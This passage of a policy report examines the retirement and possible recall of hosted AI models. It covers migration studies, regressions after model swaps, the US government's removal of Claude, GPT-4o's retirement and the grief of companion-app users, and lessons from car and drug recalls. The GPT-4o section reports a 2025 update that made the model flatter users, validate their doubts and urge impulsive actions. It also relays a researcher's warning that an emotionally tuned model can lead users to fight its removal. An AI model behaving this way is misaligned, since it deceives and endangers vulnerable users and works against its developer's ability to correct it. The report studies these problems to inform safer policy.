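Fine-tuned applications are the worst affected because the customer's extra training works only on the old model. It has to be redone on a new one, which is possible only if the customer still has the data. However, the figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 commits, and Kim inferred the type of application from the code that changed. In the smaller set that the readers checked, the medians for the three heavier types were between 224 and 411 lines. The owners of these applications were about as likely as everyone else to move late.

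Lines of code also leave out the work of choosing a replacement, testing it and getting it approved. Few projects seem to have done much testing, since only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. In 94 percent of migrations, the programmer had to edit the program itself because the model's name was written into it rather than in a settings file.

An abstraction layer is meant to solve this problem. It is software that sits between an application and the models and decides which model to call, so switching models should take one change in one place. Only 3 percent of migrations were in code that already had such a layer. Kim concludes that the layer made the fix smaller. Those migrations added a median of 20 lines, far fewer than the 164 in projects that built a layer while migrating, but projects with no layer added a median of only 8. The projects with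 no layer may have been smaller programs, in which case a layer could still save a complex application a lot of work, but these medians don't show that it does.

The layer did not make people migrate sooner. About 70 percent of the projects that had one migrated late, compared with 72 percent of those without. A layer makes it easier to switch models, but it doesn't remind anyone to switch, and it keeps calling the discontinued model until someone specifies another. The layer can also lose access to a model. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers of one such service that the model was unavailable to all of them and that the company did not know if or when it would return. Other Anthropic models still worked there, so a customer who had set up an automatic fallback could have kept working.

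A layer is most useful for moving to a different company's model, which few customers do. Among commits that named the new model, only 8 percent changed provider, and another 16 percent added a second one. Staying with the same provider works when a model is retired, because the provider has a successor ready. After a recall, the successor may share the defect, and many customers would then have to switch providers for the first time.

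### A recall that hits 1,000 applications

Among Kim's late migrations, 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. If a developer suddenly recalled a hosted model that 1,000 applications depended on, and their owners migrated at that pace, 730 applications would still be waiting for a replacement after a month and 450 after three months. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so at that pace at least 730 of the 1,000 would have regained access to their model before they had moved.

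There are good reasons to think recovery from a real recall would be faster. In a retirement, the most careful owners have already moved off the model by the shutdown date, so they do not appear in the curve. A recall would affect them too, and they would probably be among the first to recover. The readers' labels also suggest that many of the late fixes were not urgent, and a company whose paying customers are seeing errors will not usually take three months to change six lines of code.

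Recovery after a recall could also be slower than the curve suggests. The curve covers only applications that somebody eventually fixed. If the owners of 200 of the 1,000 applications abandoned them, the same percentages would apply to the other 800, and 440 would be running after three months instead of 550. The owners in Kim's data also had an announcement and usually a recommended successor. After a recall, owners might have neither, and some would wait, hoping the model would return.

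The sample is also a problem because it contains public code, including hobby projects, while software such as a bank's payment system is not on GitHub. The first-month figure is probably too pessimistic for businesses that earn money from the application. The slow tail is easier to believe because it consists of small tools that no one is monitoring, though some may matter to their users.

### The replacement gives different answers

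An application may run on a new model and still not do its job. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the drop. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the questions. A product that depended on those questions would have got worse with the upgrade.

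Moving next to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points. When Xu and Wu used a looser scoring method that allows differences in surface formatting, the drop was only 0.04 points. A person reading the answer might not notice such differences, but a program that requires an exact layout can fail.

A small manual test also supports this. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to several versions of Claude and found the most trouble in structured output. One version wrapped its data in an unrequested extra layer, and others changed the type of error the code raised.

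A newer model can do better or worse than the one it replaces, depending on the customer's prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search. On one set of searches, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56 to 36 percent. With a different prompt, the same replacement raised agreement from 39 to 45 percent. A developer can't run this check for its customers, because it would need their prompts and a record of the right answers.

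After a swap, customers could look for unreliable answers by checking those where the new model has low confidence. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared this warning sign with several others over five updates within model families. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signs did better for code and harder mathematics, so for now customers need their own tests.

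Tursio, which sells a tool that turns plain questions into database searches, had to replace GPT-4-32k when OpenAI retired it. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's existing prompts passed all of the company's tests on the old model, 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5 preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than the old model, so it didn't sort results by date when a question asked about a trend "over time." GPT-4.5 preview sometimes inserted messages that Tursio's software could not read. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio had first moved to GPT-4.5 preview, but OpenAI retired that model too, with three months' notice.

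Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month for customer-service staff. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a replacement, which started with eleven models that had passed Verint's checks on matters such as privacy and cost. Two could not keep to the required output format, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Anthropic's newer model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the best answers but was available in only one of the four non-US regions compared. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, and added an Amazon model to work with files, which Qwen could not do.

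The new system was cheaper and faster than the old one, and at least as accurate. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. So a forced move can leave a business better off if it has time to compare its options. If a model like Claude 3 Haiku had been recalled, Verint would have had to run that comparison while its customers' staff had no tool.

### Government offices and hospitals

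The best-documented cases of large institutions losing a model come from the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which was not about a defect. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a knowledge cutoff of June 2025, to the older GPT-4.1, which had a cutoff of May 2024. Employees who had built their own versions on Claude had until March 6 to move them.

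A court paused the order on March 26, and the GSA, which buys technology for the federal government, made Anthropic's models available again. Anyone who had spent those weeks rebuilding a tool could have waited, but they had no way to know that.

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which was not enough time. Officials first had to find out where they were using it, and Defense One (2026) reported that the department was asking its commands how much they relied on Anthropic. Air Force Times (2026) described staff using Excel again to search large datasets, a task Claude had done for them. Palantir, a contractor, had to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting. Some employees deliberately delayed the switch because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute with Anthropic to end.

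The head of one contractor predicted that certifying replacement systems for military use could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's whole removal of Anthropic's products took about seven months, though a safety recall would not have allowed that long. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using the products by early October, after missing an end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. The prediction may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have shortened its checks, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the migration "fast-tracked".

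People also have to relearn their tools. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called swapping the models themselves simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, worried more about the weeks afterward, when staff would check for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most experienced users would be most at risk because they had adapted their work most closely to the old model.

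Hospitals face a similar problem, though the evidence there concerns changed answers, not outages. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* gave three chatbots the same 12 cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the new answers were further from medical guidelines than the old ones. The usual advice is to test again before changing models. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends this for clinical laboratories, and *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* suggests that hospitals also freeze the version they have tested. A hospital can freeze an open-weight model, but if a hosted model were recalled, the hospital would have to choose between using an untested replacement and doing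 the work by hand until the tests were finished.

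## What happens to people who rely on a model personally?

Many people use a chatbot for company, encouragement or advice about their lives. A business can test a replacement model against a list of right answers, but someone who has talked to the same model every night for a year has no such list and may mostly miss the old model's tone. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o's rollback, return and retirement

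GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that caused the model to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and it had no pre-release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

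The rollback removed a version that was only days old, but the next removal affected a model people had used for much longer. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, after having the old model write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one who had named the model Hugh: "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

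In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen, including the restored GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, but on February 17 OpenAI removed the updated version that ChatGPT had used. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so even users who could set up API access could not get back quite the same model.

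### Why did OpenAI retire it?

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, the replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were now ready, with better personalities and a way for users to adjust how warm the replies were.

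The 0.1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

The announcement did not mention lawsuits. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists eight alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry attributes the retirement to these harms, but its summary is AI-generated and gives no evidence for the link. The link is still plausible, since in August 2025 OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But a company that thought the model too dangerous for the public would be unlikely to give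 two weeks' notice and leave a version in the API. OpenAI's stated reasons make this a retirement rather than a safety recall, though safety may have been an unstated reason.

### What the protesters asked for

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, sorted the 57,419 intelligible posts into categories Wu had defined.

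Users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o in about 40 percent of those posts, and in some they gave two. They cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship in 37 percent of the posts with a reason, and the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31 percent. They appealed to users' rights in 29 percent and said that nothing equivalent was available in 28 percent.

Nearly half of the intelligible posts made a demand. Of those, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o, some 12 percent wanted a fairer transition, such as longer notice, and only 1 percent wanted compensation or similar redress. So the movement was about more than grief, and OpenAI could have met some of its demands without keeping the model.

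These posts come from people who cared enough to use the hashtag, and who posted about ten times each on average. They leave out users who switched happily or who were upset but kept quiet. The percentages are also rough. So far, only one person has recoded a sample of 200 posts, and only for the reasons. Their coding showed moderate to good agreement with the majority verdict of five AI models.

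### Replika and Soulmate

Research on companion apps, which companies sell as friends or partners, gives a better idea of the distress. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner responded by removing erotic role play for users worldwide, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. People were posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. It had not risen in the same weeks of 2022.

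Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. Moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. Many more posts, 321, mentioned refunds. In late March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed in September 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's warning. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most experienced the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal, though a few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. Most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another service. Banks told Scientific American that users knew the chatbot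 was not a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real.

None of this shows how often losing a chatbot makes someone ill. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companion apps and found associations but no proof of cause. The reports of anxiety and withdrawal came largely from users' online posts, without standardized clinical diagnoses. Attachment can be strong, though. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things, expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for their Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Those users came from Replika's official forums, so they were probably more devoted than most.

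### When the defect is what people love

A model that agrees with everything can comfort a lonely person and endanger a suicidal or delusional one, and these may be the same person. If the developer fixes this by replacing it with a model that disagrees more, the change will feel like a loss. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports that Keep4o supporters called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless." It also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. Protest is therefore poor evidence of whether a model helps or harms the protesters, though it can still give a developer a reason to delay a recall.

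Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features on July 15, 2026, when new Chinese rules banning services that induce emotional dependence took effect. One user, a woman surnamed Chen, had built a Doubao companion modeled on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use had become an addiction that made her cling to the past, but she still grieved when the companion was shut down, and she paid to build another copy elsewhere.

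People can mourn a companion even when its replacement is technically better. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Mourning averaged 14 out of 100 with no change, 21 if the companion only understood language better, and 40 if it could also talk to, and love, thousands of other people at once. OpenAI's adjustable warmth is a sensible attempt to keep what people liked about GPT-4o without the flattery, but it can't help people who liked the model because it constantly agreed with them.

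### Do warning, tapering, exports or human support help?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures in a controlled comparison during a real shutdown. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, recommend all four for mental health chatbots, drawing on how therapists end treatment. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether planning for the end makes such a chatbot more effective.

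The Soulmate case gives some support for advance warning, because users had the chance to say goodbye that Hugh's owner wanted. But Banks did not compare them with users who got no warning. Two weeks' notice did not prevent protest over GPT-4o's retirement in February. Posting peaked around then, at a higher level than around the model's sudden removal in August, perhaps because people had time to organize or because this time the loss was final.

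Kelly and colleagues suggest withdrawing a model gradually by rationing conversations while teaching users to cope alone. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) proposes running the old and new models side by side for a while. GPT-4o's six extra months were an unplanned trial of the second approach. By the end, most use had moved to newer models, but the people who remained were presumably the most attached. China offered a possible comparison. Qwen cut off its companions at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app before deleting them. The users Sixth Tone interviewed had all been on Doubao, and several grieved despite the extra time. One tried the sister app but quickly gave up because her characters kept slipping out of role.

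Letting users export their conversations could backfire. Kelly and colleagues think saved chats can ease the transition, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of about 800 Reddit posts, found that people who believed their companion was recoverable kept trying to repair it. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, watched the companion fail again and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who considered the loss final more often reflected and moved on, although the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts as common even among some users who thought the loss permanent. An export may still be worth offering, whatever the developer does with its own stored copies, but the developer should not suggest that the companion can be rebuilt.

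Letting users return to the old version is the measure with the best experimental evidence, but a safety recall usually rules it out. In an experiment with 320 companion-app users, De Freitas and colleagues asked about half of them to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. In that half, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 among those offered no way back, and 39 among those told they could return to the old version. This seems to contradict the Reddit findings, where hope of recovery kept people from moving on. The results may differ because people in the experiment were told they could go back, while the Reddit users were guessing. If so, a developer should say plainly whether a recalled model might return, and when it will decide.

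Human support during a recall is also untested. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of counseling in which clients who had agreed to stop felt prepared, while those whose counselor ended the sessions were disappointed and worried. They want people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, to get earlier referrals and, where possible, a person to oversee the transition. But many people use these chatbots because no clinician is available, so the minimum support has to be automatic, such as a one-click link to a crisis line. Finding the people at risk could mean scanning private conversations. *The GPT-4o Shock* suggests looking for strong attachment in patterns of use instead, such as sustained daily visits, though heavy use alone won't show who is suicidal.

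### Should the removal be quick or slow?

A dangerous model can hurt someone on every day of a notice period, which is the obvious argument for withdrawing it quickly. Delay also tends to increase the eventual loss. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users in which relationships generally formed gradually, so a model that stays up longer will have more people attached to it, and their attachments will be deeper. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence, so dependence is not limited to a few unusual users. Some people may be better off after a withdrawal, since the review by Alcívar Ponce and colleagues includes reports of users who turned back toward human relationships after a disruption.

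The people a model endangers most may also be hurt most by losing it, which is the case for withdrawing it slowly. A sudden shutdown takes away their support, perhaps during a crisis. It also may not end the danger, because many will recreate their AI companion on another service, which could have weaker safeguards. Kelly and colleagues would rather preserve some form of access than carry out even the best-planned shutdown.

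Whether a developer withdraws a model immediately or on a schedule should depend on how the model does harm. If its answers are encouraging suicide, the developer should stop them and provide crisis support immediately. Similarly, under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Kelly and colleagues quote, psychologists should end therapy that is harming the client, but also offer counseling beforehand and suggest alternatives where they can. If the danger is a dependence that builds over months, keeping the model running for a few more weeks on a fixed schedule adds less risk, especially if the developer closes it to new users immediately.

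Restricting a model can give the developer time to withdraw it more slowly. Switching emotional conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI did in September 2025, deals with the riskiest use first and leaves the rest of the service running. The developer will still face a backlash. Of the Keep4o posts that made a demand, 21 percent objected to this and similar interference with the model's behavior.

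## How do car makers carry out a safety recall?

US law on car recalls dates from 1966. The agency that enforces it, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles about 1,000 recalls a year. Car makers have had to work out how to find their customers, ration scarce repairs and decide who may keep driving a defective vehicle until a repair is available. Even so, on average about a quarter of recalled vehicles remain unrepaired more than a year later.

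### From the defect to the free repair

A recall starts when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. Manufacturers start most recalls. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the agency influenced only 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, but those covered about half of the recalled vehicles.

The manufacturer then has five working days to send NHTSA a report on the defect and its plan for a free remedy. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971) is a letter in which the agency discussed this rule with a truck maker that wanted 15 days. The five days start only when the company determines that the defect affects safety, so the deadline does little to speed up a company that is slow to reach that conclusion, as General Motors was with its faulty ignition switches.

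Next the manufacturer has to find the owners. Every vehicle has an identification number, and state motor vehicle departments keep a record of who registered it. For recalls that began in 2023, the average completion rate was 67 percent for vehicles but below 28 percent for tires, child seats and other equipment, which have no such register. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to registration. When no registration records exist, the manufacturer has to notify its distributors and any buyers it knows of.

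The car maker must send owners a letter by first-class mail within 60 days of reporting the defect to NHTSA. The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* requires the letter to describe the defect clearly, assess the risk and explain how to get the free remedy. Owners can look up recalls on NHTSA's website using their vehicle identification number.

The U.S. Code lets the manufacturer repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one or refund the price minus depreciation. Manufacturers usually choose repair. If the manufacturer has not repaired a car adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long, and the manufacturer must then offer a replacement or refund. The manufacturer must also have a plan to reimburse owners who paid for the same repair shortly before the recall. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first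 sale. The section on remedies does not require the manufacturer to lend the owner a car or pay for lost time.

The law is stricter for businesses than for private owners. A dealer cannot hand over a new car until someone has fixed the defect. Rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. But no federal law requires other owners to get the repair, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO estimated that 1 in 6 cars used for ride-hailing had at least one open recall.

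### When the danger is known but the repair is not ready

From 2021 through 2025, manufacturers had a final repair ready within 60 days in 79 percent of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53 percent of the recalled vehicles. Large recalls tend to take longer, presumably because suppliers have to make more parts. About 31 million vehicles, a fifth of those recalled, were in recalls where the final repair took more than six months to be ready.

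The manufacturer must meet the deadline for the letter even if there is no repair yet. It sends an interim notice about the danger, then a second letter when owners can book the repair. Sometimes a temporary change to the car removes the risk in the meantime. A rental company that has made such a change may rent the car out again but is not allowed to sell it.

For the most dangerous defects, the manufacturer or NHTSA tells owners not to drive the car, or to park it outside and away from buildings if it could catch fire while parked. Such warnings can prompt owners to get repairs. Among 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning, the share repaired rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent by October, according to NHTSA. But nobody enforces the warnings. NHTSA reported that one person died after a crash in which an airbag part ruptured in a 2006 Ranger already under the warning.

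A free loan car makes it easier for an owner to stop driving a recalled car, but the owner may struggle to find out whether one is available. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) found that most manufacturers left loan cars to local dealers and did not always know which dealers offered them, so their recall letters were vague about availability.

### How Takata's replacement parts went to the riskiest cars first

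The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators that can explode in even a minor crash. By September 2024, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths from them in the United States (Claims Journal, 2024). Buretta, the independent monitor of the recalls under Takata's settlement with NHTSA, calls them the largest and most complex in US history. They covered about 67 million inflators in cars from 19 manufacturers. Because a car can have more than one of the inflators, the number of vehicles is lower, at more than 40 million according to the trade newsletter DealershipGuy.

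There were not enough replacement parts for everyone at once. In November 2015 NHTSA issued its *Coordinated Remedy Order*, relying partly on its power to speed up a recall when delay risks death or serious injury. Under the order and its later amendments, NHTSA put the vehicles into 12 priority groups, mainly according to their age and their exposure to heat and humidity, which all make an explosion more likely. It divided the country into three zones, with Florida, Texas and Hawaii in the most dangerous and Maine and Minnesota in the least. An old car in Miami would get a new inflator well before a newer car in Minneapolis.

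Manufacturers had to have parts for the first group by March 2016 and for the third by December of that year. They had until September 2020, nearly five years after the original order, to start on the last group, and its owners could keep driving until then.

NHTSA had also ordered manufacturers to finish the first three groups by the end of 2017. Three years after that deadline, the completion rate for those groups had passed 80 percent. The rationing had sent parts where they would do the most good, but some owners in those groups never brought their cars in. Across the first ten groups the rate was 79 percent, which Buretta considers historically high, since recalls of older cars typically stall at about 60 percent. Twelve years after the main recall began, more than 4.8 million vehicles still have the defective inflators, according to data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, reported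 by DealershipGuy.

### Why many owners never get the repair

The average completion rate was 73.4 percent for recalls that began in 2024. It has ranged from 61.5 to 73.4 percent since 2014, with no steady improvement. NHTSA generally measures the rate after five quarters of reports from the manufacturer and excludes cars that have been exported, stolen or scrapped.

A car's age makes the biggest difference to whether it gets repaired. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) reports that in recalls from 2018 to 2022, owners had 84 percent of the cars repaired when the oldest car in the recall was no more than three years old, compared with 34 percent when it was at least ten. People with new cars go back to the dealer for warranty work, and the dealer usually has their address. Older cars change hands and go to independent garages.

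Completion also varied with delay, averaging about 67 percent when the repair was ready within 60 days and about 45 percent when it took a year or more. Owners may lose interest after being told there is no part for their car. The Takata recalls probably exaggerate this gap because they involved both old cars and long waits. But in a statistical model NHTSA built to predict completion, delay was one of the three most useful factors, along with the car's age and manufacturer.

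Many recall letters never reach the owner. Buretta reports that 20 to 30 percent of the ownership records for older unrepaired vehicles change within a year. Once about 60 percent of the recalled cars have been repaired, the registration data is wrong for roughly half of the rest, even if the manufacturer updates it often. Companies in the Takata recalls began adding addresses from insurers, utility bills and auto parts stores.

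Other owners got the letter and ignored it. One manufacturer sent people to owners' homes to ask why they had not had the repair. Of these owners, 29 percent had not understood that it was urgent, 28 percent did not use dealers and 14 percent could not be without their car. Another 29 percent said the car no longer ran, so some cars counted as unrepaired are not dangerous.

Home visits and more convenient repairs helped get more cars fixed. In a Houston trial, 85 percent of the owners who spoke to a canvasser booked a repair. When canvassers could offer to send a mechanic to the owner's home or workplace, three-quarters of completed repairs were done that way. Letters with a state motor vehicle department's logo also worked, perhaps because some owners had suspected that the manufacturer's offer of a free repair was a trick. After one such mailing in Arkansas, repairs rose to about three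 times the expected level. These methods cost more than an ordinary letter, and most manufacturers adopted them only after the monitor and NHTSA pushed them to.

### Recalls by software update

A manufacturer can fix defects in a car's software over the internet, without the owner visiting a dealer. Recalls fixed at least partly this way covered 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025, about 15 percent of all vehicles recalled that year. The law still treats them as recalls, so the manufacturer has to file the same report as for any other recall. These recalls are the closest parallel to patching a hosted model, especially when one company owns every car.

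In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released software that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to September 22. Engineers found the cause in October. The company had installed a fix on all 3,067 cars by November 17, and then decided on December 2 to call this a recall.

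Waymo updated every car in under two weeks, faster than any recall by mail could, but an update does not always remove the danger. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the company to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. The original fault resembles the one in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, since in both cases a routine release changed behavior that had been acceptable.

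Waymo also restricted its cars while it worked on a repair. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from faster roads when they might flood. It filed the report in May, while it was still developing the final repair.

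A second case that spring shows the risk of lifting a restriction too early. In April, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had made changes to prevent this, but on May 18, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these cases partly to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Customers lost the faster routes for about five weeks but could still get a ride on city streets.

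### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer starts with better customer records than a car maker, because every customer of a hosted model has an account and the developer can see which accounts are still sending requests. But these records have similar gaps. As Kim found with model retirements, the contact on an account may be a contractor who has left, just as a car's registration may name a previous owner. When a cloud company resells the model, the developer may know as little about the final customer as a tire maker knows about the drivers who use its tires. Car makers dealt with these gaps by updating their records often and getting businesses closer to the customer to pass on the warning.

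The free remedy would partly work for AI models. A developer could repair the model, provide an equivalent one or refund the customer, and a limit like the 60-day rule would stop it from promising a repair indefinitely. But a refund that helps a driver buy another car may be of little use to a business, because a month's fees don't pay for rebuilding and retesting its software. US car law doesn't show how to compensate for that loss, since its remedies cover the defective car but not the owner's lost time.

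An AI recall also has to set priorities differently. In the Takata recalls, NHTSA rationed replacement inflators because they were scarce, and ranked cars by how likely the defect was to hurt someone. A developer that has repaired a hosted model can in principle return it to everyone at once, but computing capacity for the fallback may run short if thousands of customers switch to it on the same evening. It would make sense to rank customers by how much the outage would hurt them, and so serve hospitals and emergency services first.

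The biggest difference is that most recalled cars stay usable while their owners wait for the repair, whereas recalling a hosted model cuts off every customer at once, including those who would have been in the lowest priority group. A restriction like Waymo's can avoid this if the developer can identify the dangerous uses and block only those.

Letting drivers wait for a repair is also easier to justify than letting users keep a recalled AI model. Most of the airbag inflators would never have exploded, and the people in the car faced most of the danger. If criminals are using a model to attack other people, the users who most want to keep it during the wait are the ones the recall is meant to stop.

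## When does a drug recall itself harm patients?

A patient who stops taking a recalled medicine loses its protection, which can be more dangerous than the defect. By contrast, a recalled car usually stays usable until the repair is ready, and an owner who stops driving it can take a bus. In *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns patients of the danger of stopping a recalled medicine. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that companies recalled in 2018 because some of it contained a probable carcinogen.

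### Recall classes and depth

FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines three classes of drug recall according to how dangerous the product is. A recall is class I if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. It is class II if the harm would be temporary or reversible, or if serious harm is only a remote possibility. It is class III if the product is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a bottle with a minor labeling error.

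A recall's class usually determines how far down the supply chain it reaches. In a class III recall, the company generally takes back only the stock that wholesalers hold. A class II recall generally extends to pharmacies, and a class I recall extends to patients, who get instructions about the medicine they have at home. In class II and III recalls, patients can generally keep taking what they have unless the company or FDA tells them otherwise. Under FDA rules, a recall plan must take into account whether essential products will remain available, but a company can start the recall before the agency reviews its plan.

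Many recalls cover only certain batches, which the industry calls lots. A batch may contain an impurity or carry the wrong label while other batches, and other companies' versions of the drug, are fine. If the drug itself is harmful even when made correctly, as with the painkiller Vioxx, the company has to withdraw it altogether, and patients can't solve the problem by changing brands. This is different from what FDA calls a "market withdrawal", which is the removal of a product over a violation too minor for legal action.

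All customers of a hosted AI model use the same weights, so recalling it is more like withdrawing a drug altogether than recalling a bad batch. Customers have to find a different product, as patients would.

### Why companies recalled valsartan

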